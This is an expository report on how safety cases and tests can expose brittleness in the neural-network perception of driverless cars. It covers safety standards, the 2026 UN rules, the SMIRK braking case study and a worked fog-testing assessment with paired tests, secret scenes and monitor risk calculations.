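| ISO/TS 5083 | technical specification published in 2025 | design, verification and validation of complete level 3 and level 4 systems | none |
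| AMLAS | method from the University of York, 2021 | a safety argument for one machine-learning component, with 34 supporting items | none |

ISO/PAS 8800 applies the ideas of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. It is the most relevant of the four to training data because it treats a gap in the data as a possible cause of a hazard. UL 4600, written mainly by Philip Koopman, covers much more than the networks, including maintenance and how people interact with the car. All four are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

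AMLAS gives the most detailed procedure for a single network. It has six stages:

1. Define which part of the system the argument covers.
2. Turn the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements for the network.
3. Specify and collect the data.
4. Train the network and check it on internal test data.
5. Test it on verification data that had no influence on the training.
6. Install it in the complete system and test it there.

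Testing on separate verification data detects overfitting only in the narrow sense, so the data requirements in stage 3 must ensure that the data cover the whole operational design domain.

The requirement for one network can also be less strict than the requirement for the car. Lohn notes that ISO 26262 allows a developer to meet its strictest level, D, by combining two components that each meet only level B, if they are properly independent. If two networks learned from the same drives, the safety case has to show that they are properly independent.

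### The new UN rules

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems on 24 June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum put identical rules into two international agreements. Members of the 1958 agreement accept each other's vehicle approvals, but the US, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

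The version under the 1958 agreement, Regulation No. 185, was not yet in force in late 2026. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July, and countries have six months to object to it (United Nations, 2026). This fits a UN official's forecast that the regulation would take effect in January 2027.

The rules require a manufacturer to do four main things, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a site that tracks vehicle regulations:

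- run a safety management system
- test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads
- document a safety case for the whole driving task
- monitor the vehicles after their release and report on their safety

WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that the simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria.

The rules contain no single pass mark. According to a session record on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in March that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass or fail criteria. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, makes the same point about the January draft and notes that authorities may demand audits or further tests.

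The system has to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, but the manufacturer has some freedom to decide what that means. In May 2026, Britain proposed guidance under which the manufacturer would explain how it applies this standard, for example with a model of a reference driver (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). The manufacturer's choice can considerably affect the verdict on the system, as Xiao and colleagues showed with three models of a safe driver.

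How much of the operational design domain the tests must cover is also partly open to interpretation. Foretellix, which sells testing software, argues in *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* that the tests must represent the whole domain, including its boundaries, and that a count of miles or test cases is not enough. The company has an interest in this reading, but following it would also do the most to expose brittleness. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a guidance document that covers the structure of the safety case went to the forum's November 2026 session.

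### EU, British and US law

The EU has had approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The original version includes an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation, but manufacturers may use another if they can justify it. The current consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026.

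At an average speed of 30 km/h, that is one death per 186 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 560 million miles without a death to demonstrate this rate, roughly twice as far as Waymo's cars had driven by June 2026. A new system cannot have such a record before it is approved, so even with a numerical target, the safety case has to rely mainly on other evidence.

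Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act leaves the detailed conditions for authorising a vehicle to later regulations, and the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

In the US, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and NHTSA does not approve a driving system before its release. The US voted for the UN rules, so it must consider them in its own rule-making but does not have to adopt them. In October 2026, NHTSA submitted a paper to the UN group listing possible chapters, including safety cases, remote assistance and work zones, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Neither the vote nor the paper makes a safety case compulsory under federal law.

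### SMIRK, a safety case that anyone can read

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator. Borg and colleagues at Swedish research institutes and companies built it to show what a complete AMLAS safety case looks like. They published the requirements, the software, the test results and 185 gigabytes of data.

The system works in four steps:

1. A radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
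2. A neural network checks whether the camera picture shows a pedestrian there.
3. An out-of-distribution detector compares that part of the picture with the training data and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar.
4. If the detector accepts the picture and a few simple rules do not contradict it, the car brakes as hard as it can.

The operational design domain is deliberately limited to rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, with a speed limit of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

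Borg and colleagues identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something that is not a pedestrian. They designed SMIRK not to brake for unfamiliar objects because they reasoned that a driver can still brake if SMIRK misses someone, but can do nothing about sudden braking. In a driverless car, nobody else would brake, so the same design could be deadly. Lohn similarly argues that detectors of unfamiliar inputs become less useful as automation increases, because the car can no longer hand control to a person.

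The data had to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the pictures had to show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle and at speeds of up to 15 km/h. The researchers sent eight simulated people through 616 scenarios each, and added 100 scenarios with simple shapes such as cones and cubes.

They then split the data by person, training the network on three people and using three others for the final test: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male road worker. This is a harder test than a random split of the pictures, but the distribution shift is still mild because everyone walks along the same simulated road.

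### What the SMIRK results show

Engineers who had not helped to develop the network ran the final test, and concluded that SMIRK met all its requirements. These are three of the results:

| Measure | Limit | Network alone | With the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses | 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 0.13% | 2.3% |

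Without the out-of-distribution detector, SMIRK would have exceeded the limit on false detections. The detector brought false detections within the limit but made the system miss about 18 times as many pedestrians at close range. The published limit for sequences also rises from 1 per cent in the requirement to 3 per cent in the test, and SMIRK with its detector meets only the higher limit.

The average also obscures how often the system missed one pedestrian, the road worker. The detector caused 2,762 additional misses, all within 50 metres, and 92 per cent of them were pictures of him. Each person walked through the same scenarios, so there were about 29,000 pictures of him at that distance, and the complete system missed him in about 9 per cent of them. That is above the 7 per cent limit, and one of the robustness requirements is that the system must detect pedestrians whatever their appearance.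 Borg and colleagues checked the children because they considered them the most difficult group, but the system missed them in only 0.8 per cent of the pictures at close range.

The detector had probably learned what pedestrians look like from the three people in the training data, who wore casual or business clothes. It then treated work clothes as a sign that the object was not a pedestrian. SMIRK also keeps ignoring any object the detector has rejected once, so a single error can last for the rest of the encounter.

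Tests of the complete braking system did not reveal the problem. The researchers ran 25 scenarios with pedestrians, which covered every pair of conditions but only about 1 per cent of the 2,430 possible combinations. SMIRK braked immediately in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two, both of which began with the person no more than 20 metres away. Only four of the 25 scenarios involved the road worker.

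AMLAS requires a log of known errors. SMIRK's log records that the out-of-distribution detector was unreliable within 10 metres, so the researchers switched it off at that range. It also records that the network did worse when part of the person was outside the picture. The network missed 16 per cent of these people, and the complete system missed 22 per cent. Elsewhere, Borg and colleagues note that their simulated scenes contained very few things other than pedestrians, so the network had little chance to learn to tell pedestrians from other objects. They warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

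The safety case argues only that the recognition component meets its safety requirements within its design domain, and it assumes that those requirements are right. The researchers took the accuracy requirement of 93 per cent from an example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it was achievable. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of deaths or injuries, so a system could meet every requirement in such a case and still be too dangerous to use.

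### What companies publish

Companies reveal much less about their safety cases. Waymo described its method in a 2023 paper, *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, including a "case credibility assessment" that examines the structure of the argument and the quality of the evidence. Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, published an outline of its safety case in 2021. The main claim, that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads, rests partly on claims that they drive proficiently and respond safely to faults.

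These publications show which questions the companies ask but contain little of the evidence about the networks. Borg and colleagues published SMIRK's errors for each group, so anyone can find the road worker in its results, but outsiders cannot examine Waymo's pedestrian detection in this way.

Outside audits can fill part of this gap. Waymo has said that the testing company TÜV SÜD audited its remote assistance programme and its work with emergency services. Such an audit checks whether a company has sound procedures and follows them. It would not necessarily reveal that a network overlooks a certain type of ramp-closure sign. To find that out, the auditor needs to test the network or at least see test results broken down by condition.

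### Arguing for a conclusion already reached

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. A team that has to show its system is safe will look for evidence of safety, and may overlook or explain away evidence against it. She thinks safety engineers should instead try to show that a system is unsafe.

The loss of a British military aircraft supports her concern. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for decades, and that they had missed the danger that caused the fire. A company with millions of miles of safe driving could make the same assumption about its cars.

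Independent review, which defenders of safety cases cite as a guard against this bias, helps only if the reviewers have access to the detailed results, enough time to examine them and the power to refuse approval. According to the inquiry, the Nimrod's independent adviser supported the safety case without reading the main reports. SMIRK's separate test team was a stronger safeguard, but it still accepted an average that concealed the failure with the road worker.

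As another safeguard, developers can write down the defeaters before testing. If SMIRK's developers had stated in advance that a miss rate above 7 per cent for any one person would defeat the claim, they would have had to change the detector or withdraw the claim, because the miss rate for the road worker was 9 per cent. A fixed list also makes it harder to relax a limit after seeing the result. But the list includes only problems that someone has thought of, so it cannot cover the unknown hazardous scenarios of ISO 21448. UL 4600 partly addresses this by requiring developers to keep checking the claims while the cars are in use.

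Regulators could instead rely on fixed tests with a pass mark, which would leave developers less room for persuasive argument. But developers soon start training a learned driving function to pass a published test, as the home advantage in Gao and colleagues' study suggests. An assessor can avoid this by keeping some test scenes secret and replacing them after each assessment.

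## An assessment worked through

An assessor can check a driving system for brittleness one function at a time. This example uses a fictional driverless car with cameras, lidar and radar that drives on country roads at up to 100 km/h and sometimes meets a fog bank. All the figures for its tests, its monitor and the fog are illustrative.

The assessment has seven steps:

1. List the distribution shifts that the car may meet, using the operational design domain and records of past incidents.
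2. Write down what the car should do in each case.
3. Build pairs of scenes that differ only in the shift.
4. Keep some of the scenes secret from the developer.
5. Run every scene in closed loop in a simulator.
6. Repeat a sample of the scenes on a test track.
7. Repeat the tests for each new software release.

### Shifts and expected behaviour

The car's operational design domain includes fog with a visibility of at least 50 metres, so the assessor starts with fog of different densities, down to 50 metres of visibility. Incident records can reveal shifts that a list of weather conditions could miss. The Tesla crashes that NHTSA reviewed, for example, involved glare, airborne dust and vehicles ahead that the software did not detect. The fog tests should therefore include a stopped vehicle.

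| Shift | Reason for including it | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Fog bank, visibility 50 m | limit of the design domain | enter at 54 km/h or less and stay in lane |
| Stopped vehicle inside the fog | past crashes | stop, or pass it safely |
| Dust instead of fog | past crashes | the same as in fog of equal visibility |
| Low sun on the fog | past crashes in glare | the same as without the sun |
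| Fog beside a clear road | check for needless braking | keep driving normally |
| Visibility below 50 m | just outside the design domain | stop in a safe place before the fog |

The limit of 54 km/h follows from how far ahead the car can detect something. Suppose it detects a stopped vehicle at 30 metres in the densest permitted fog, reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 m/s². From a speed of *v* metres per second it needs

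stopping distance = 0.5*v* + *v*² ÷ 10

which is exactly 30 metres at 15 m/s, or 54 km/h. To slow down gently to that speed from 100 km/h, the car has to recognise the fog bank about 105 metres before it gets there. If it detects the stopped vehicle at only 20 metres, the safe speed falls to 43 km/h.

An assessor needs the developer's measurements for this calculation. In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for similar measurements, including the greatest distance at which its system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. The agency also asked how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after it comes into view, and which conditions the system cannot recognise.

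### The paired test

The assessor builds 400 pairs of scenes, following the design that Gerstenecker and colleagues used in Fail2Drive. Both scenes in a pair have the same road, traffic and stopped vehicle in the lane, but only one has a fog bank. The car passes if it stops or steers round the vehicle without hitting anything or leaving the road.

| | Passes in fog | Fails in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in clear air | 360 pairs | 28 pairs |
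| Fails in clear air | 4 pairs | 8 pairs |

The car passes 388 scenes in clear air (97 per cent) and 364 in fog (91 per cent), a net loss of 6 percentage points. In the four pairs it passed only in fog, the car may have driven more slowly and so had more time to stop.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain the loss. It ignores the 368 pairs in which the car had the same result twice. If fog made no difference, each of the other 32 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test compares the actual imbalance with the typical imbalance of 32 tosses:

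*z* = (28 − 4) ÷ √(28 + 4) = 24 ÷ 5.66 ≈ 4.2

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 50,000 tests. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the loss is 3.3 to 8.7 points.

Pairing helps most when the roads are difficult. If the car had failed 108 pairs in both conditions instead of 8, its pass rates would have been 72 and 66 per cent. With two unrelated sets of 400 scenes, those rates would give a *z* of only about 1.8, and the assessor could not rule out chance. With pairs, *z* is still 4.2, because the calculation leaves out roads that the car fails in both conditions.

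The calculation assumes that the pairs are independent. If the assessor built them from eight variations of each of 50 places, all 28 losses might come from seven places and all four gains from one. The fair comparison would then count places instead of pairs, and chance would produce a split at least as uneven as seven to one about 7 per cent of the time. The assessor should also run some clear scenes twice with different random seeds, to see how often the result changes without any fog.

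### Why the average is not enough

A pass rate counts a light bump and a crash at full speed as one failure each. An average of the stopping margin, the distance left between the car and the stopped vehicle, can fail to show that there were any crashes at all. Suppose release A stops 12 metres short of the vehicle in all 400 fog scenes. Release B stops 14 metres short in 380 of them, but would have needed another 26 metres to stop in time in the other 20. Both releases have an average margin of 12 metres, but release B hits the vehicle 20 times, at about 58 km/h if it was braking at 5 m/s².

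A tail measure uses only the worst results. For example, the average margin in the worst 5 per cent of scenes is 12 metres for release A and −26 metres for release B. With 400 scenes, the worst 5 per cent are 20 scenes, but the worst 1 per cent are only four, so an assessor who wants to measure the worst 1 per cent needs many more scenes or a search for hard ones.

The assessor also has to find out which conditions the car fails in. In the paired test, 100 of the fog scenes had a visibility of less than 75 metres, and the car failed 33 of them. It failed only 3 of the other 300. The overall failure rate of 9 per cent is therefore a poor estimate for either group of scenes.

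### Secret scenes

A developer can overfit to a test without training on it. Suppose the developer has 20 versions of a network, each of which would pass 91 per cent of all possible fog scenes. On a fixed set of 400 scenes, chance alone would spread their scores, and the best of the 20 would pass about 93.7 per cent. If the developer picks that version, its score overstates its ability by almost 3 points. (The effect is smaller if the versions tend to fail in the same scenes.)

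Gerstenecker and colleagues published their scenes and tools, and protect the benchmark with a rule against training on them. This may be enough among researchers, who gain little from a score that others cannot reproduce. A company whose launch depends on the result has a stronger motive to break the rule, and an outsider without access to the training data would struggle to prove that it had done so.

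The assessor therefore divides the 400 pairs at random, gives 200 to the developer and keeps 200 secret. If the car passes 183 of the public fog scenes and 181 of the secret ones, there is no sign that the developer has fitted the network to the public half. If it passes 195 of the public scenes and 169 of the secret ones, the assessor should judge the car only by the secret half. The assessor should also hold back at least one whole type of shift, such as smoke, because new examples of a familiar type show only whether the car can handle that type.

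Secrecy is hard to maintain. The assessor has to run the secret scenes on its own computers, since a simulator at the developer's office would record them. A track test with the developer's car also reveals the scene, because the car stores its sensor data. Secret tests are also harder to challenge, because a developer that fails one can't check whether it was fair. Publishing the scenes after each assessment would solve this, but the assessor would have to write new ones each time.

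### From the simulator to the track

The track test shows whether the simulated results hold for a real car. The assessor picks 20 fog scenes that the car failed in the simulator and 20 that it passed, then recreates them with fog machines and a soft dummy vehicle. Suppose the car again fails 18 of the first 20 and passes all of the second 20.

The simulator looks reliable, but 20 passes out of 20 are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14 per cent in such scenes. This matters because the car passed 91 per cent of the simulated fog scenes. If it failed one in ten of those on a real road, its overall failure rate in the fog tests would be about 17 per cent instead of 9.

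A larger sample would help, but each run also provides measurements that are more informative than a pass or fail. If the car detects the dummy at 30 metres in the simulator and at 22 metres on the track, the simulated fog is too easy for its sensors, even if all 40 pass-or-fail results agree.

### From a failure rate to a risk

The tests contain far more dense fog than the road does. Suppose that weather records put visibility below 75 metres in only 3 per cent of the fog banks that the car will meet. The failure rate for an ordinary fog bank is then

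0.03 × 33% + 0.97 × 1% ≈ 2%

If the car meets one fog bank every 2,000 miles, it has one hazardous event every 2,000 ÷ 0.02 = 100,000 miles. In a hazardous event, the car could not have avoided a stopped vehicle in the fog, but it crashes only if a vehicle is there. If one fog bank in 50 contains a stopped vehicle, the car crashes once every 100,000 × 50 = 5 million miles.

A runtime monitor can reduce this risk by recognising that the network is failing and making the car slow down in time:

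hazardous events per mile = fog banks per mile × failure rate × share of failures that the monitor misses

The table's last column applies the result to a fleet that drives two million miles a week, as Waymo's did in October 2025 according to NHTSA.

| Monitor | Failures it catches | One hazardous event every | Events per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100,000 miles | 20 |
| Mostly independent of the network | 90% | 1,000,000 miles | 2 |
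| Blind to many of the same inputs | 50% | 200,000 miles | 10 |

A monitor that misses the same inputs as the network leaves five times as much risk as the better one. A developer who tests the monitor on fog in general can overlook this. The monitor might detect 99 per cent of all fog banks and still miss half of those in which the network fails, for example because both classify a uniformly white picture as an empty road.

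The assessor should therefore run the monitor on the 36 fog scenes that the car failed. If the monitor catches 32 of them in time, its estimated catch rate is 89 per cent, but with so few scenes, it could actually miss anywhere from about 3 to 26 per cent of failures. The fleet could then have a hazardous event as rarely as every 3 million miles or as often as every 400,000. To narrow this range, the assessor has to collect more failures, which a search-based test can also help find.

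### Lohn's levels for unfamiliar conditions

Lohn proposed in 2020 that safety standards should set requirements for unfamiliar conditions. Existing standards define integrity levels by how often a function may fail, either per hour or per use. Lohn suggests a third type, in which certifiers would sort conditions by their distance from the training data, from "near" to "very far", estimate how often the system will meet each class, and set the performance it must reach in each.

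For the fog example, suppose that the certifier allows one hazardous event per million miles in total:

| Distance from the training data | Fog banks per million miles | Highest failure rate allowed | Hazardous events allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near (visibility above 150 m) | 385 | 0.1% | 0.39 |
| Medium (75 to 150 m) | 100 | 0.3% | 0.30 |
| Far (50 to 75 m) | 15 | 2% | 0.30 |

Without a monitor, the car fails in 1 per cent of fog banks with visibility above 75 metres and 33 per cent of those with visibility below it, so it misses all three requirements. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the failures in every class lowers these rates to 0.1 and 3.3 per cent. The car then meets the total requirement of one event per million miles, so a certifier who looked only at the total would approve it, but it still fails the requirement for dense fog.

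Whether failures are counted per use or per hour can also change the result. In the general industrial standard IEC 61508, a failure rate of 2 per cent per use meets only the lowest of four levels, and 0.2 per cent meets the second lowest. The car does much worse when failures are counted per hour. At an average of 40 mph, even one hazardous event per million miles is one every 25,000 hours, while the least strict automotive level in Lohn's survey corresponds to one failure in a million hours. The per-use levels in IEC 61508 are meant for functions needed no more than about once a year. A car that drives 50,000 miles a year meets 25 fog banks, so the hourly scale fits better. Lohn cautions that tolerable failure rates are only part of what the levels involve, and he offers the numbers only as a rough guide.

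The hardest part of his proposal is measuring distance from the training data, because two changes can look equally large but have quite different effects. Mathematical measures exist, but Lohn thinks qualitative classes may prove more useful. In his own experiment, he altered 1,000 photographs in ten ways, at ten strengths each, and ran five image classifiers on them. Many small blocked patches, similar to falling snow, reduced accuracy more than one large patch that hid about the same share of the picture.

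### Who should write and run the tests

Lohn's proposal is about what to measure, while Cummings is more concerned with who sets the criteria and where the tests take place. She wrote in 2021 that demonstrations are no substitute for testing, and that companies and regulators should work together to develop clear criteria and certification protocols before the public can use such systems. This would not itself require an independent tester, but she later argued that companies should not police themselves, which supports using one.

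She also uses NASA's nine-level scale of technological maturity to distinguish between a relevant environment and a realistic one. Artificial fog on a closed track is a relevant environment. A realistic one would be a country road at dawn, with real fog, dirty sensors and impatient drivers behind the car. To cover a realistic environment, the seven steps would also need a series of supervised drives in real fog.

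Others want standard tests that every car must pass. An advocacy group has proposed a federal "vision test" that would set minimum standards for how well a car detects, identifies and responds to vulnerable road users (CleanTechnica, 2025). An industry association supports a federal rule requiring a core set of behavioural tests, although the two groups probably disagree about the timing.

If the tests are public, every developer knows what its cars must do, and buyers and regulators can compare the results. But developers will tune their networks to the tests, so a pass becomes weaker evidence each year. A failure remains informative, because a car that fails a test its developer has tuned it for is unlikely to do better in an unfamiliar scene. Public tests therefore work well as a minimum requirement, and regulators can use secret tests to decide whether a car that meets it is safe enough.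 They could publish the pass criteria and most types of scene, but keep the individual scenes and a few types secret.

Secret tests can be much longer than a human driving test. Lohn points out that examiners cannot test every human operator in depth, whereas all the cars in a fleet can run the same program. A thorough test of that program covers the whole fleet, but any fault it misses is in every car.

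### Acceptance thresholds

The assessor should set the thresholds before the tests begin. These must limit both the drop in performance from clear air to fog and the failure rate in each class of fog. Without the second limit, a car that drives equally badly in clear air and fog would pass.

By the rule of three, the car would have to pass 150 dense-fog scenes without a failure to show that its failure rate in dense fog is below 2 per cent. It would have to pass 3,000 thin-fog scenes without a failure to show a rate below 0.1 per cent. The 400 pairs are enough to detect a loss of 6 points, but far too few to prove that a good car meets these limits.

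A developer whose car fails the assessment could narrow the operational design domain instead of improving the network. Suppose it keeps its cars off the road whenever forecasters expect dense fog, and this avoids 80 per cent of dense fog banks. Without a monitor, hazardous events would fall only from about 10 to about 6 per million miles. Thin fog rarely makes the car fail, but it is so much more common than dense fog that it causes about half of the original 10 events.

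### Access and cost

How much an assessor can find out depends on what the developer provides:

| Access | What the assessor can check |
|---|---|
| The sealed driving software, run in a simulator | whether the car passes or fails |
| Also the object lists and the monitor's output | whether perception, planning or the monitor was at fault |
| Also the training data | whether the tests resemble it, and which conditions it lacks |

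Few outsiders get the third kind of access. NHTSA told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it does not approve systems in advance (*Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?*, 2025), so an assessor in the US generally needs the company's consent. The agency can demand data once it has opened an investigation. In its July letter to Tesla, it asked for ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the visibility monitor, and warned of penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A company can ask NHTSA to keep such material confidential. An independent assessor could offer similar protection by publishing the results for each type of scene but not the data.

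Simulation takes much less time than track testing. If the assessor runs all 800 scenes three times and each run takes two minutes, 20 computers can finish in four hours. The 40 sampled scenes and their clear versions make 80 track runs, which take 20 hours at four runs an hour, or longer if wind disperses the fog. The assessor also has to pay skilled people to write the expected behaviour and new secret scenes for each assessment.

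Skipping tests can cost more than running them. Cummings cites a US government audit of military programmes that had treated technologies as ready for realistic conditions when they were not. In those programmes, 60 per cent of the growth in costs came after production had begun.

### Testing each release

A new release needs to go through the whole simulated test again, as Waymo's school bus regression showed. The assessor can use the same paired calculation to compare the old and new releases in fog. Suppose the new release passes 20 scenes that the old one failed, and fails 8 that the old one passed. The pass rate rises by 3 points, and *z* is about 2.3, so the improvement is probably real. But the eight new failures still need an explanation. If all of them involve a stopped lorry, the developer should not release the software just because the pass rate rose.

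Track tests for every release would be too slow for a company that updates its software every few weeks. The assessor could reserve them for new sensors, a new simulator or a large change in the simulated results.

Urgent fixes leave assessors even less time. Waymo began installing its school bus hotfix six days after deciding on it, according to NHTSA's recall report. To check such a fix, an assessor needs a short set of secret scenes ready in advance.

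### When to reopen the case

The developer and the assessor should agree before the launch which events will reopen the assessment. For the fog function, these could be:

- a collision or near miss in fog without an alarm from the monitor
- six or more hazardous events in one week
- many more fog banks than one per 2,000 miles, for instance after the service expands to a coastal town
- a new type of camera, lidar or radar, since Cummings notes that a new sensor requires engineers to recalibrate and retrain the software that combines the signals
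- any repeat of a fault that the developer has reported as fixed.

The limit of six events a week follows from the risk calculation. With the better monitor, the fleet should average two hazardous events a week, and would have six or more by chance in about 1.7 per cent of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the monitor catches only half the failures, the average is ten, and the fleet would reach the limit in 93 per cent of weeks.

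The company can't count these events from its monitor's alarms, because the monitor missed the ones that matter. The company could have people review a random sample of drives past weather stations that reported fog at the time, and check whether the car was slow enough. If the sample covers a tenth of the drives, the assessor has to adjust the weekly limit to match.

In the school bus case, NHTSA's recall query, *Effectiveness of recall remedy for Waymo AVs passing stopped school buses*, dates from November 2026. If the last trigger on the list had been agreed in advance, the violation in Austin on 12 January would have reopened the case ten months earlier. The review might have found that the software fix worked and that the fault lay in the remote agent's wrong answer. In the fog example, the company would keep its cars out of fog during such a review but could still drive them in clear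 weather.
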